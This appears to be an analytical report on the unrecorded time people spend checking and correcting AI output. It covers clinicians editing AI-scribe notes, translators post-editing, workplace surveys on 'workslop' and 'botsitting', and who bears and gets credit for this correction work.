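*The Effect of Ambient Artificial Intelligence Documentation on Clinician Workload* (Kashiouris, Miner and colleagues, 2026) found that clinicians in 14 emergency departments typed 722 fewer characters in notes drafted by an AI scribe, but spent about as long revising them as they spent revising their own drafts. This doesn't show whether the scribe saved time overall, because the study counted editing only after a first draft existed. It left out the time clinicians spent composing ordinary notes, which is the work the scribe replaces. The study also excluded any period of more than 60 seconds without keyboard or mouse activity, so it may have missed some of the time clinicians spent reading carefully.

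### Post-editing in translation

Translators call it post-editing when they correct a machine translation instead of translating from scratch. The translator typically sees the original beside the machine version, checks each sentence against it, and corrects mistranslations, omissions and inconsistent terms. A machine translation is easier to verify than a medical note in one respect, because the translator can reread the original, while the doctor has to rely partly on memory of a conversation.

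The translation scholar Hans Krings divided post-editing effort into three kinds. *Estimating post-editing effort* (2019) uses these categories to compare ways of judging machine translation.

- Temporal effort is the time the work takes.
- Technical effort is the physical editing, such as inserting, deleting and moving words.
- Cognitive effort is the thinking needed to find what is wrong and decide how to correct it.

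The time, technical effort and cognitive effort that a single correction takes can differ widely. The wrong budget figure in the office assistant's briefing, for example, takes seconds to replace but far longer to find. Researchers can time the work and measure technical effort by logging keystrokes, but they have to infer cognitive effort from signs such as pauses.

*Assessing Post-editing Effort in the English-Hindi Direction* (2021) found that post-editing took 63 percent less time and 59 percent fewer keystrokes than translating from scratch, with similar quality. Translators paused 63 percent less often, but their average pause was 12 percent longer, plausibly because the routine sentences were already translated and the remaining decisions needed more thought. The savings are much larger than in any of the scribe trials, but they come from a single language pair, and translators spend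 far more of their working day writing than doctors do.

*Estimating post-editing effort* notes that translators often say they would rather start afresh than post-edit a machine translation with too many problems. By then they have already lost time reading and judging it. *DivEMT* (2022) therefore recorded both how many seconds professional translators spent on each word of the original and how much they felt they had gained from the machine translation.

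Krings's division also helps explain the medical studies. The share of words a doctor changes measures technical effort, and it can be zero even when the doctor has read the note very carefully. In the emergency departments, clinicians typed less, spent as long editing as before, and said the work was less demanding. These findings are compatible because they concern different kinds of effort. However, the reports of less demanding work come from only 25 survey responses before the scribe was introduced and 15 afterwards.

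### What a name and a rate change

Because post-editing is a recognised service, translators can quote a price for it. Agencies commonly pay a percentage of the translator's normal rate per word, and an international standard, ISO 18587, sets requirements for the process and the people who do it. This recognition has not necessarily made the work better paid, because translation companies adopted post-editing to raise productivity and reduce costs, including the rates they pay translators.

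A translator earns more per hour by post-editing if the percentage of time saved is larger than the percentage discount. Suppose a translator charges 10 cents a word and translates 500 words an hour, earning $50. If post-editing takes 63 percent less time, as in the English-Hindi study, the translator can finish about 1,350 words an hour. At 60 percent of the normal rate, that brings in $81 an hour, and the translator would still earn $50 at 37 percent of the rate. But if the machine output is poor and post-editing saves only 20 percent of the time, the translator finishes 625 words an hour and earns $37.50 at the 60 percent rate. When the parties agree on the discount before seeing the output, the translator bears the cost of bad machine translation. A translator who has timed the work can at least use the figures to ask for a better rate or turn the job down.

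Doctors have no such rate. Researchers have begun to call doctors' editing "post-editing" too, but in the clinic it is part of signing the note. Clinicians at Irvine explained that some edits do bring in money, because more detail in the note helps to justify a higher charge for the visit. Correcting a note that attributes a spouse's transplant to the patient protects the patient but earns nothing extra.

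Doctors' corrections to AI drafts give software companies valuable data about their products, even where nobody schedules time for this work. The figures on how many words the UC Davis physicians changed came from the scribe's vendor, and *Actionable Feedback* (2026) analyses clinicians' edits to a commercial scribe's drafts as a way to improve the model.

By default, UC San Diego's AI-assisted replies told patients that the named doctor had "reviewed and edited" the message. In one of the published examples, that line already appears at the end of the unedited draft, so a doctor who sent the draft unread would give the same assurance as one who had spent five minutes correcting it.

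Medicine also offers a closer comparison than translation, because some doctors used to work with human scribes, whose work was a recognized, paid job. UW Health has reduced the number of practitioners using remote human scribes from 250 to 35 since it introduced the AI scribe, and its costs have fallen by $4.4 million. The trial found that practitioners there saved time on average, but most of them had previously written their own notes, so doctors who lose a human scribe may fare differently. *Ambient Documentation Systems in Emergency Medicine*, a review, describes a pilot in one emergency department where physicians spent 4.3 minutes in each adult patient's notes with an AI scribe and 1.8 minutes with a human one. With the AI scribe, they also wrote more of the text themselves. Over 20 patients, the difference comes to 50 minutes of a physician's time, which a hospital would miss if it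 counted only the scribes' wages.

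## How unchecked AI output passes work to colleagues

A doctor who edits an AI draft knows its source and can correct it before anyone relies on it. In an office, the first person to read an AI draft closely may be a colleague who doesn't know that AI wrote it.

### How the work moves

Suppose the assistant gets the two-page briefing from a model, skims it and sends it to the manager, all within five minutes. One paragraph recommends that the department "align spending with priorities", and the manager has to work out whether this refers to a real proposal. The budget figure looks odd and the briefing gives no source, so the manager has to find one. The manager then either sends questions back and waits, or rewrites the paragraph.

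Checking the briefing will probably take the manager longer than it would have taken the assistant, who knows what the request was and which documents the model had. If the assistant could have checked it in 20 minutes and the manager needs 40, skipping the check saves the assistant 20 minutes but adds 20 minutes to their combined work. If five managers each check the briefing separately, skipping the check adds 180 minutes overall. The assistant does none of this extra work and so has little reason to prevent it.

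*What Makes a Great Co-Worker in an AI-Native Workplace?* (Choudhuri, Meijer and colleagues, 2026) traces this problem to a 1994 paper by Jonathan Grudin on how software for groups can benefit one person by giving another extra work.

Researchers at BetterUp, a company that sells leadership coaching, and Stanford University's Social Media Lab introduced the term "workslop" in September 2025. They wrote that workslop "transfers the effort from creator to receiver", as quoted by Gizmodo. According to ACS, the Australian Computer Society, they said the receiver has to decode the content, guess at missing or false context, and often redo the work or have an awkward conversation with the sender.

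### The workslop survey and its $9 million

BetterUp's *Workslop is the new busywork. And it’s costing millions* reports on an online survey of 1,150 full-time US desk workers in August and September 2025. Forty percent had received workslop in the past month, and they spent an average of one hour and 56 minutes dealing with each instance. Using the salaries respondents reported, BetterUp estimates the cost at $186 a month for each affected worker, and at more than $9 million a year for an organisation of 10,000 people.

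The second figure does not follow from the first unless one also knows how many people receive workslop. ITPro's *Why AI 'workslop' is bad for employees and costs businesses millions* gives the missing number, an estimated prevalence of 41 percent:

10,000 employees × 41% × $186 × 12 months ≈ $9.15 million

The $186 is therefore the monthly cost for each person who receives workslop, although BetterUp and several news reports call it the cost per employee. Averaged over all employees, the cost is about $76 a month. If the cost were $186 for every employee, the total would be $22 million.

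In the 2026 preprint *Workslop*, Liebscher, Lee and colleagues from the same team report similar results for 962 desk workers. Of these, 38 percent had received workslop, and they lost about 3.4 hours a month to it. That is a little under two instances a month at the earlier figure of 1 hour 56 minutes each. Averaged over all employees, the loss is about 78 minutes a month, or less than 1 percent of working time. A company with 10,000 desk workers might spend a billion dollars a year on pay, so nine million dollars would also be less than 1 percent of its payroll.

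### The time a recipient would have spent anyway

The calculation counts all the time people spent on workslop as a loss, but they would have spent some time on the same work if a person had written it. Alex Liebscher, a researcher at BetterUp, told the journalist Katie Jacobs that each instance takes about 20 minutes more than if the sender had not used AI. On that basis, recipients would have spent around 96 of the 116 minutes anyway. Counting only the extra 20 minutes reduces the monthly cost per recipient from $186 to about $32, and the annual cost for 10,000 employees from $9.15 million to about $1.6 million.

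Even the smaller figure leaves out the time senders save. If AI saves the assistant an hour of drafting and adds 20 minutes to the manager's work, the organisation saves 40 minutes overall, although the manager has good reason to be annoyed.

However, the 20-minute comparison assumes that the sender would have produced the same document without AI, and some people would not have bothered. A colleague who sends an unrequested ten-page analysis because it took one minute to generate adds the full 116 minutes to the reader's work. Open-source maintainers similarly have to review changes that nobody would have written by hand. The average instance therefore probably adds between 20 and 116 minutes, depending on how much workslop replaces ordinary work rather than adding to it. Liebscher's comparison is also hard to check, because nobody can observe how long a recipient would have spent on a version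 that the sender never wrote.

### Who sends workslop

Nolan (2025), in *Is AI-generated ‘workslop’ to blame for a lack of productivity gains?*, reports that just under half of workslop passes between colleagues at the same level. Eighteen percent of respondents had received it from people who report to them, and 16 percent from managers or others above them. A manager can send a bad draft back, while a junior employee may feel obliged to make sense of whatever the manager sends. However, the respondents' examples in MacLellan (2025) include managers who redid a direct report's project themselves.

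Estimates of how many people send workslop differ widely. Axios' *AI "workslop" sabotages productivity, study finds* (2025) reports that 18 percent of AI users admitted to sending it, while 52.7 percent of the desk workers in the preprint said they had sent at least some. The difference more likely reflects how the researchers asked and whom they counted than an increase in the share of people who knowingly send poor work.

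In the preprint, people were more likely to send workslop if they trusted AI highly, had little say over whether to use it, worked for an organisation that encouraged AI use, or felt unable to speak up at work. These are correlations, but people might plausibly send a poor draft if their employer expects visible AI use and they don't feel safe admitting that the draft is poor.

Workslop also damages working relationships. About half of the people surveyed thought less of the sender's creativity, ability and reliability, and Liebscher told Jacobs that nearly a third were less willing to work with them again.

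### What recipients object to

Choudhuri and colleagues studied these objections in more detail at Microsoft. They interviewed 22 employees and surveyed 1,534 others in July and August 2026. In an optional question, they asked what respondents considered good and bad practice when a colleague uses AI on work that reaches them. They could classify 991 of the answers, and an answer could fit more than one category. These are some of the categories.

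| View expressed | Respondents | Share of 991 |
|---|---|---|
| Senders should read and verify AI output before passing it on | 630 | 63.6% |
| Senders should understand the work well enough to answer for it | 216 | 21.8% |
| Skipping this moves the work to the recipient | 187 | 18.9% |
| Recipients look for signs that nobody reviewed the work, and lose trust | 149 | 15.0% |
| Senders should say that they used AI, and how much | 118 | 11.9% |
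| AI use needs no special disclosure, or not using AI is the real lapse | 50 | 5.0% |
| A "please verify" label hands the check to the recipient | 14 | 1.4% |

The 18.9 percent is not an estimate of how many Microsoft employees receive unchecked AI output, because the question asked for opinions about good and bad practice. Some of the 187 may have been stating a principle rather than describing their experience, and other respondents may have received such work but written about something else. Only a tenth of the 20,000 people invited responded at all, and people with strong views were probably more likely to respond.

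The answers are more useful for showing how work gets passed to colleagues. One employee's colleague asked AI to summarise a document the employee had written, then asked the employee whether the summary was correct. Another employee complained of reviewers who ran a generic AI review of the employee's code, which the employee could have done alone. A third asked colleagues questions and received chatbot answers. In all three cases, the recipient could have got the same output directly from AI but still had to read what the colleague sent.

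A "please verify" label is honest, and a recipient who knows that nobody has checked a briefing is better off than one who assumes that somebody has. But the label doesn't shorten the check, and one respondent said that colleagues who attach it are "subcontracting the work". A note such as "I have checked everything except the five dates" would, if true, leave the recipient only the dates to check. Forty-eight respondents wanted senders to state what they had checked.

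Distrust can add to the work later. One respondent who had received obvious slop expected to be on guard for anything else from the same person. Even if that person's next ten briefings are sound, their colleague will spend time checking them all. Some recipients also judge by surface signs such as long dashes or stock phrases, which are weak evidence of how carefully anyone reviewed a text. They may think a sender careless for leaving the model's style alone, even if that sender checked every figure, and may not notice when someone has removed the dashes without checking anything.

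Some respondents blamed employers. One said that everyone pastes their work into AI, and that they did too because the company told them to. This fits the workslop preprint, in which organisational encouragement correlated with sending workslop.

### What Glean's 11 hours and 6.4 hours measure

Glean, a company that sells AI tools for finding and using a business's internal information, surveyed 6,000 people between December 2025 and January 2026, mainly about the time they spend on AI they use themselves. All of them worked full time and mostly on a computer. Half were in the United States, and a quarter each were in Britain and Australia. *The Work AI Index 2026* (Hinds, Hoffman and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI automation saved these workers about 11 hours a week, and that they spent 6.4 hours a week on what it calls "botsitting", which includes checking AI output and other tasks.

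| Activity | Hours a week | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Supplying context | 2.3 | Finding the latest file, explaining who the audience is |
| Supervising output | 2.2 | Verifying sources, checking assumptions |
| Debugging | 1.7 | Rewriting a request, changing models, starting again |
| Other | 0.2 | Cleaning up AI work after a handover, moving between tools |

Correction therefore takes about four of the 6.4 hours, and most of the rest is preparation. Explaining to a model who will read a briefing adds to the time spent using AI, but an assistant would have to explain the same thing to a human colleague.

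Hinds and colleagues treat the 11 hours as a gross saving. They write that botsitting is using up the gains, and Glean's *The hidden work of making AI usable* puts the loss at more than half of the time saved. Subtracting the 6.4 hours of botsitting from 11 leaves a net saving of 4.6 hours, but this is right only if respondents had not already subtracted that time when they estimated their savings. Someone who says that AI saves two hours on a report may mean that the whole job, including checking, now takes two hours less. If most respondents answered this way, the net saving is the full 11 hours, and subtracting 6.4 counts the botsitting twice.

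The 11 hours may also have been calculated from the share of work that AI automates, rather than estimated directly as time saved. Respondents said that AI automates 27 percent of their output, and 27 percent of a 40-hour week is 10.8 hours. If so, the 11 hours are the time the automated work would have taken by hand, and all the time spent using AI must be subtracted, not just the botsitting. According to the report, botsitting takes up 37 percent of respondents' time with AI, which implies a total of about 17 hours a week. Subtracting 17 hours from 11 gives a net loss of about six hours. That is hard to believe when 75 percent said AI made them more productive, although some of the 17 hours may have produced benefits other than automation.

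The survey is therefore compatible with a large saving, a modest one or a loss, depending on what respondents meant by time saved. Only 13 percent said AI had significantly improved their organisation's performance, but this doesn't settle the question either. People might use the hours they save for work that doesn't change the organisation's results, and most employees can't judge those results well.

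Hinds and colleagues also found that 69 percent of AI users admitted to "botshitting", which they define as delivering AI work that one hasn't verified, doesn't fully understand or couldn't defend. But their count includes using AI tools that the employer hasn't approved, so someone who uses an unapproved chatbot and checks every word would be counted. The 41 percent who sometimes deliver AI output they couldn't explain if asked are a better indicator of work that might burden a colleague. Twelve percent deliver output they believe is wrong.

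### The Workday and Zapier surveys

The software company Workday reported a smaller loss of time than Glean. According to The Next Web's *AI is saving workers hours a week*, 85 percent of employees in Workday's research save between one and seven hours a week with AI, and nearly 40 percent of the time saved goes to rework. Someone who saves seven hours would lose about 2.8 of them and keep 4.2. The article describes the 3,200 respondents as business leaders, so some may have been estimating other people's time.

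Zapier, which sells software that automates work between applications, surveyed more than 1,100 people who use AI at large US companies. Tech Newsday's *Survey shows workers spend up to 4.5 hours a week* (2026) reports that 58 percent spent at least three hours a week revising or redoing AI output, and 35 percent spent five hours or more. Even so, 92 percent said AI made them more productive. Trained employees spent more time refining output than others but were much more likely to think it worthwhile. Time spent on corrections is therefore a poor measure of failure on its own, because it also rises when people use AI for more of their work or correct its output more carefully.

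### How far to trust these surveys

The companies behind these surveys sell remedies for the problems they found. BetterUp follows its workslop figures with a pitch for its coaching platform. Glean, whose business is giving AI tools access to company information, found that 35 percent of people whose tools lack access to important company information clean up after AI every week, compared with 24 percent of those whose tools have it. Zapier's report recommends tools for coordinating AI systems, according to Tech Newsday. The numbers may still be accurate, and academics worked on both the BetterUp and the Glean research. But a company is likely to ask about problems that its product solves and to put the most striking figure in the headline.

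The samples also differ from the general workforce. Zapier surveyed only AI users. Hinds and colleagues acknowledge that their respondents use AI more, hold more senior jobs and work in technology more often than average, but report that their main findings hold after they adjust statistically for such differences. The workslop preprint describes its sample as representative of full-time US desk workers, so it is the best of these sources on how common workslop is, though only for that group.

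The workslop survey's definition also influences the answers. According to Axios, respondents saw the definition but not the term itself. Even so, the definition describes AI content that "masquerades as good work", which can remind people of a bad experience. Respondents also had to judge whether a colleague had used AI, and colleagues often don't say. They could mistake a vague memo written without AI for workslop and not notice that a good memo was written with AI's help. The 40 percent also includes anyone who received a single bad document in a month, even if they received a hundred good ones.

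All the time figures rely on people's memory or impressions, which can be wrong. The developers in METR's first trial believed that AI had made them faster when it had made them slower. People remember an afternoon spent rewriting someone's slides more easily than a two-minute correction, so the average of nearly two hours per instance may be too high. Short corrections to one's own drafts are also easy to forget, which could make the weekly totals too low. Time logs and controlled comparisons would give better evidence.

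The most serious gap in the headline figures is the lack of a comparison with work done without AI. People have always had to correct one another's drafts. When METR asked maintainers to review human-written code that had already been merged, the maintainers rejected about a third of it. A survey that finds people spend four hours a week correcting AI output can't show whether AI added those hours or replaced five hours of correcting human work. Liebscher's 20 minutes is the only figure here that addresses this, and it is much less dramatic than the totals in news reports.

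### Where the surveys agree

Despite these problems, the Glean and Zapier surveys both found that large majorities say AI makes them more productive and that many also spend hours each week correcting it. Supervising and debugging take 3.9 hours a week in Glean's survey, and most of Zapier's respondents reported at least three hours. The workslop survey and the Microsoft study both found that people think less of colleagues who pass on unchecked output. This agreement makes it likely that the correction work and the harm to colleagues' reputations are real, but the time estimates may still be imprecise because people in different surveys can make the same errors of memory.

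Several of these figures measure different things and should not be compared directly. The 1 hour 56 minutes per instance of workslop is about five times the 19 to 23 minutes that Glean's respondents spent on an average clean-up, but Glean asked about AI-assisted work in general, while workslop is by definition work that fails at its purpose. The 40 percent in the workslop survey is a share of people, whereas Workday's 40 percent is a share of the time saved. Zapier asked about hours spent revising AI output in general, while the BetterUp and Stanford researchers asked about work that arrived from someone else, although news reports use the word "workslop" for both.

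Two of the surveys can give a rough idea of how much work passes between colleagues, once their figures are converted to minutes a week. In the preprint, people who receive workslop spend an average of 3.4 hours a month on it, or about 47 minutes a week. Averaged over recipients and non-recipients, that is about 18 minutes a week. Glean's "other" category, which includes cleaning up after colleagues, is 12 minutes a week. The definitions differ and the similarity may be a coincidence, but both averages are far below the roughly four hours a week that Glean's respondents spent on correction work overall. Most correction work therefore seems to stay with the person who used the AI. The burden on colleagues is uneven, though, and a manager who collects drafts from a large team could easily spend more time on it than the average recipient.

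## Why the correcting goes unrecorded and uncredited

A manager who spends an afternoon correcting a team's AI drafts has little to show for it except ordinary-looking documents with other people's names on them. Sociologists described this kind of work among nurses, clerks and domestic servants long before language models existed.

### Invisible work and articulation work

Susan Leigh Star and Anselm Strauss (1999), in *Layers of Silence, Arenas of Voice*, argued that no work is visible or invisible in itself. People see work through indicators, such as the hours on a timesheet or the duties in a job description, so whoever chooses the indicators strongly influences what counts as work. A family that employs a cleaner sees the clean house and may barely notice the cleaner. In a hospital everyone sees the nurses, but much of what they do is taken for granted. The assistant who corrects a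 briefing is closer to the nurse, because colleagues know the assistant and read the briefing but don't see the half hour spent looking up figures.

In *Making Work Visible* (1995), Lucy Suchman observed that the further one is from a job, the simpler it looks, and that in many kinds of service work, the better the work is done, the less the people who benefit notice it. A director who receives a correct briefing and knows a model drafted it will naturally conclude that the model gets briefings right.

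Strauss used the term "articulation work" for fitting the parts of a job together and getting the job back on track when something unexpected happens. If a hospital scan runs late, somebody has to phone the surgeon, hold the bed and tell the family. Job descriptions rarely include this work because they list only the job's separate parts.

AI systems need articulation work too. "An AI solution, in theory, doesn't actually get us very far," the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish said, according to MIT Sloan. She and her colleague Elizabeth Anne Watkins studied Sepsis Watch, a system at Duke University Hospital that predicts which emergency patients will develop sepsis. The nurses who watched the scores and phoned the doctors had to work out when to interrupt a busy doctor and how to pass on a prediction without seeming to dictate a diagnosis.

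One person can do some correction work without coordinating with anyone. *Making Generative AI Workable at Work* (Abdulhamid, Nyairo and colleagues, 2026) draws on 2023 interviews with 27 people at 21 small businesses in Kenya and Nigeria. For them, producing a draft was rarely as hard as making it defensible enough to send to a client. The researchers call this second task release work. It included checking the draft against the standards of the trade, finding a real source when the model's reference led nowhere, and deciding what AI should not write at all. Release work is even easier to overlook than articulation work, which involves at least one colleague who can remember it.

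Whether anyone planned the work also matters. Crick (2026), in *Botsitting*, describes a paper that uses "botsitting" more narrowly than Glean did, to mean checking and correcting that an organisation did not anticipate. A company that builds a review step into a process can name a reviewer and set time aside. Botsitting in the narrower sense is the work those arrangements fail to cover. The same hour of checking could therefore be scheduled at one company but not at another.

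### What records leave out

Most organisations count finished items, such as briefings delivered or customer queries closed. A briefing that needed two hours of correction counts the same as one that needed none. Software projects are a partial exception, because they keep reviewers' comments and earlier versions of the code. Word processors can keep earlier versions too, but somebody would have to compare them to find the corrections, and the comparison wouldn't show any checks that found no errors.

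A successful correction also removes the evidence that anyone needed to make it. Take the 100 short briefings from the checking rule, of which 20 contained an error. The assistant's checks caught 16 of the errors, and four reached a meeting. A manager who sees only the finished briefings would put the model's error rate at 4 percent. At that rate, a check would save an average of

0.04 × 0.8 × 50 = 1.6 minutes

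This saving is less than the 5 minutes each check takes, so the manager would have good reason to tell the assistant to stop checking. But the true error rate is 20 percent, and each check actually saves 8 minutes. For every 100 briefings, stopping would waste five hours, an average of 3 minutes each, and let 20 errors reach meetings instead of four. The model would seem to the manager to have got worse.

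Managers who count only the faster drafting make a related mistake. The office assistant's two-page briefing had a gross saving of 59 minutes and a net saving of 29. At 100 such briefings a month, a department would report 98 hours saved when it had saved 48. If a colleague who reports to a different manager does the correcting, that colleague looks slow to their own manager, while the drafter's manager sees a productivity gain.

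### Workers who hide their use of AI

A worker who hasn't told their manager that AI wrote a draft can't easily ask for time to check it. *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (2025), a survey led by the University of Melbourne, included 32,352 workers in 47 countries. More than half of those who used AI at work said they had avoided revealing it, and more than half said they had presented AI-generated content as their own.

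*The Fabricated Front* (van Nuenen, Sachdeva and Chopra, 2026) examines what people conceal and from whom. The researchers analysed 1,250 interviews that Anthropic had published, in which an AI interviewer asked people about their use of AI at work for ten to fifteen minutes. A language model classified the transcripts, and two people checked a sample of 50. The researchers separated signs of identity, such as whether a text sounds like its sender, from signs of labour, such as how much effort or attention went into it. For identity, they counted 464 cases of people letting AI obscure the signs and 344 of people trying to prevent this. For labour, they counted 822 cases of the first kind and 50 of the second, so most people were content for the finished work to hide how much they had done.

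Some workers who hid their use of AI had done very little. One software developer finished a piece of research in 16 minutes, let the employer think it had taken all day, and took a long weekend. But others were hiding extra work. Someone new to administrative duties described removing filler from AI-written reports, replacing unfamiliar words, and perhaps adding a grammatical error so that colleagues would know a human was involved. A technical writer whose clients wanted AI-assisted text that detection software would not flag had to disguise the text and test every citation by asking the model for a specific sentence from each source. Van Nuenen and colleagues call such effort "invisible upkeep". A manager who sees only the finished reports cannot distinguish the developer from the technical writer, and so may set deadlines that are far too generous or far too tight.

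The same developer said that programmers at the company shared their AI tools with one another but hid them completely from management. If this is common, the people who set deadlines don't know how much correction AI output needs. Van Nuenen and colleagues think it is common, but they base this on close reading of selected interviews and did not count how often it occurred. The participants also came from online recruitment platforms and described their own behaviour to an AI, so the numbers are only a rough guide to other workplaces.

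Workers have reasons to keep quiet about using AI. Earlier research cited in the paper found that people who disclose it can seem less competent and lose trust. One interviewee, who owned a small handyman business, realised that the firm's graphic designer was relying on AI. The owner never raised it with her, but started writing her instructions as if prompting the model directly, and wondered about skipping "the middleman". Junior employees may have the most to lose from being judged this way, because others are still deciding how good they are, and AI also tends to help less experienced workers most.

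Requiring everyone to declare AI use would not reveal the correction work. A box marked "AI used" looks the same whether nobody has read the draft or someone has spent two hours correcting it. Van Nuenen and colleagues recommend that organisations specify which parts of the work a person must do and who is entitled to see evidence of it.

### Promotion for output

The economists Fahn and Li argue that employers judge people by visible deliverables, while checking is slow and largely unseen. AI makes deliverables quick to produce, so an analyst who wants to look productive can send out ten unchecked reports in the time a colleague takes to produce six careful ones. An annual appraisal may be over before anyone discovers the errors. Fahn and Li see this as a rational response to incentives rather than a failure of work ethic. As an example of the consequences, they cite Deloitte Australia,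 which agreed in October 2025 to refund part of its fee for a 237-page government report that cited nonexistent papers and misattributed a legal quotation.

One proposal is to make "catching a subtle error" a path to promotion. This would help the manager who repairs a team's drafts, but it is hard to do well. If an employer counts the errors people catch, the people given the worst drafts have the best chance of promotion. An assistant who gave the model the right budget file and so had nothing to correct would score zero. People could also inflate their totals by correcting commas. Someone who carefully checks a sound report and finds nothing has done the same work as someone who finds three errors in a bad one. To reward both fairly, the employer would need someone else to recheck some of the reports, which would add to the correction work.

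### The moral crumple zone

People who check AI output may get no credit for it, but they can still be blamed when an error gets through. Elish (2019) coined the term "moral crumple zone" for cases where a person is held responsible for a system's failure despite having had little control over it. The front of a car crumples in a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argues that the nearest human similarly absorbs the blame, which protects the technology and the organisation behind it.

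One of Elish's cases is the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A relief valve stuck open and let cooling water escape. The operators thought the valve was closed because a light in the control room had gone out, but this meant only that the valve had received the signal to close. Much of the blame nevertheless fell on the operators.

An office reviewer can end up in a similar position through lack of time. If a company expects a reviewer to approve 40 AI-drafted letters in an eight-hour day, each letter gets 12 minutes. If a proper check takes 20, the reviewer can check 24 letters properly and approve 16 unread, or check all 40 badly. Either way, the reviewer signs all 40. If one of them harms a customer, the company can easily establish who signed it, but may never ask who set the target. UC San Diego's system added a line to its drafts stating that a doctor had "reviewed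 and edited" the message, and that line creates a similar risk for a doctor with a full inbox.

Woods's double-bind concerned people who were responsible for decisions but had no real authority to overrule the machine. The letter reviewer has that authority and can reject any letter, but will miss the target by doing so.

A person blamed for an AI error is not always in a moral crumple zone. In 2023 a New York judge fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 over a court filing that cited cases invented by ChatGPT. One of the lawyers had signed it without reading the cases. Looking them up would have been quick and was part of a lawyer's job, so the blame seems fair. Whether blame is fair depends on how much the person could realistically have done, which is hard for an employer to judge without a record of how long checking takes. The cost also does not always fall on an individual. In the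 Deloitte case, the firm gave money back.

### Who does the correcting

In July 2026, the Notre Dame-IBM Technology Ethics Lab and the nonprofit All Tech Is Human held two workshops with matching questions, one for mid-level professionals and one for senior leaders. They published the results in September as *Two Views of the Same Transformation*. Participants described new tasks that job descriptions and performance reviews often omitted, including validating AI output, training colleagues and turning a general AI strategy into something a team could use. The researchers call these tasks "glue work". Some staff called the checking "babysitting AI slop", according to Neely's *Invisible work of AI adoption* (2026), a summary by a commercial adviser.

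Middle managers often said that the work of correcting AI output fell to them. Senior leaders wondered whether they would still need middle managers, but also worried about losing the mentoring and training that build expertise. As Husler notes in *'Invisible work' of AI falls disproportionately to middle managers, women*, middle managers were already doing much of what the executives feared losing. A company that removed them because of its productivity figures might learn only afterwards how much they had been correcting.

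The evidence on gender is thinner than Husler's title suggests. Some participants said that women did a disproportionate share of the new work, but the workshops did not measure who did what. The evidence on unrewarded work in general is better. In an experiment by Babcock, Recalde and colleagues (2017), groups of three needed one member to volunteer for a task that paid the volunteer less than the other two. Women volunteered about 50 percent more often than men in mixed groups, but men and women volunteered at similar rates in single-sex groups. The researchers concluded that women volunteered more because people expect them to, not because they enjoy such tasks more. Checking a colleague's AI draft is the same kind of task, so the participants' impression is plausible. Testing it would require records of who corrects what, which hardly any employer has.

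How much correcting people do can also depend on where they work. The Kenyan and Nigerian workers had to rewrite text that did not reflect local rules and institutions, and replace images that misrepresented African people and places. Colleagues in London or New York would have had less of this work with the same tools. The interviews date from 2023, and newer models may fit these markets better, but productivity figures from American offices would not show whether they do.

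### Freelancers who repair AI work openly

For some freelancers, correcting AI output is the whole job. InternetUA's *Компанії наймають фрилансерів виправляти помилки ШІ* (2026), citing the Guardian, reports that 10,760 advertisements on Freelancer.com between August 2025 and June 2026 mentioned fixing AI or AI errors, an increase of 87 percent. Most concerned graphics, followed by video editing, proofreading and writing. Requests to repair AI-made software and websites were 8.3 times as common as in 2023. The San Antonio Observer describes a developer whose jobs included fixing unstable apps and replacing customer-service chatbots that had leaked sensitive data.

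These clients acknowledge that the output needs repair, but they often underestimate how much. Southern (2026), in *AI Slop Cleanup Job Listings Up 87%, Report Says*, reports that freelancers complain of low offers. One client offered the illustrator Todd Van Linda about $500 to correct 13 to 15 AI-generated pictures for a children's book, expecting each to take 15 minutes. At that pace, 14 pictures would take three and a half hours and pay about $143 an hour, more than twice Van Linda's usual $65. But Van Linda thought good repairs could take much longer, and at $65 an hour, $500 pays for only 33 minutes per picture. Another freelancer, asked to fix about 100 AI-generated tarot cards, said a single image could take two or three hours. At two hours per picture, Van Linda's job would have paid about $18 an hour.

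The disagreement was about how long the corrections would take, and Van Linda could settle it by turning the job down. A salaried assistant rarely has that option. Because the salary stays the same however long a correction takes, nobody has to estimate the time in advance.

Being able to refuse work helps less when someone needs the money. In *Les nettoyeurs de résultats d’IA*, Guillaud (2026) describes Lisa, a designer in the same Guardian article, who used to make logos and illustrations and now mostly receives requests to repair AI images. Her yearly income has fallen by 60 to 70 percent. Guillaud also cites research showing that freelance job offers exposed to automation fell by 21 percent in the eight months after ChatGPT's release. In such a market, clients can pay badly even when they know exactly what work they are requesting.

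### The case against making it visible

Star and Strauss warned that making work visible can bring surveillance as well as recognition. They discussed nurses at the University of Iowa who had drawn up a standard list of nursing tasks so that hospitals would recognise and pay for this work. A detailed list gets more of the work recognised, but it also gives managers more to time and compare, and leaves nurses less room to use their own judgment.

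A log of AI corrections would raise the same problem. Suppose one employee takes 20 minutes to check a briefing and another takes 40. The second may be more thorough, be new to the subject, have a disability that slows their reading, or have received a worse draft. The log would show 40 minutes regardless of the reason. If managers use it to rank people, the quickest way for employees to improve their ranking is to check less, which the log was supposed to prevent.

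People who expect to be watched may also stop experimenting. In a field experiment at a Chinese mobile-phone factory, Ethan Bernstein (2012) put curtains around some production lines so that managers could not easily see the workers. Output rose by 10 to 15 percent, partly because workers could try better methods without explaining themselves. Assembling phones is very different from checking text, but the developers who shared their AI tools with one another and hid them from management behaved similarly.

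Fahn and Li also warn that employers may choose work because it is easy to measure. A firm that can't tell whether a subtle analysis is right may break it up into standard pieces that anyone can verify. That would make checking visible, but Fahn and Li expect it to produce narrower jobs with less room for judgment.

Corrections are also valuable as training data, as the makers of AI scribes have recognised. HumanSignal's *Freelance Graphic Designer* (2026), a job advertisement, offers up to $9 an hour for rating designs and correcting flawed slides to help train AI models to judge design quality. Applicants need a qualification in design or the arts and at least two years' experience. Freelancers who take the job at least know what their corrections are for and are paid for them, whereas an office worker whose employer logs every edit might supply the same kind of data for no extra pay and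 help to automate part of their own job.

Recording less can avoid some of these risks. To decide how much checking time to allow, an employer needs only a team's total over a few weeks, without names or copies of the edits. That would be enough to show that 40 letters a day is too many. It would not help the assistant who wants credit for careful checking at the next appraisal, which requires a named record.

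## How to measure the time spent correcting

A team that records only its checking time can't tell whether AI saves time overall. It has to compare the total time a job takes with AI, including any time colleagues spend on it, with the time the same job takes without AI.

### The net time account

Let T be the time a task takes without AI, and a the time that goes into prompting the AI and waiting for it. The other letters are those of the checking rule: c is the time to check, p the chance of an error, d the chance that the check finds it, F the time to fix it and L the time lost if it slips through. Then

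net time saved = T − [a + c + p × d × F + p × (1 − d) × L]

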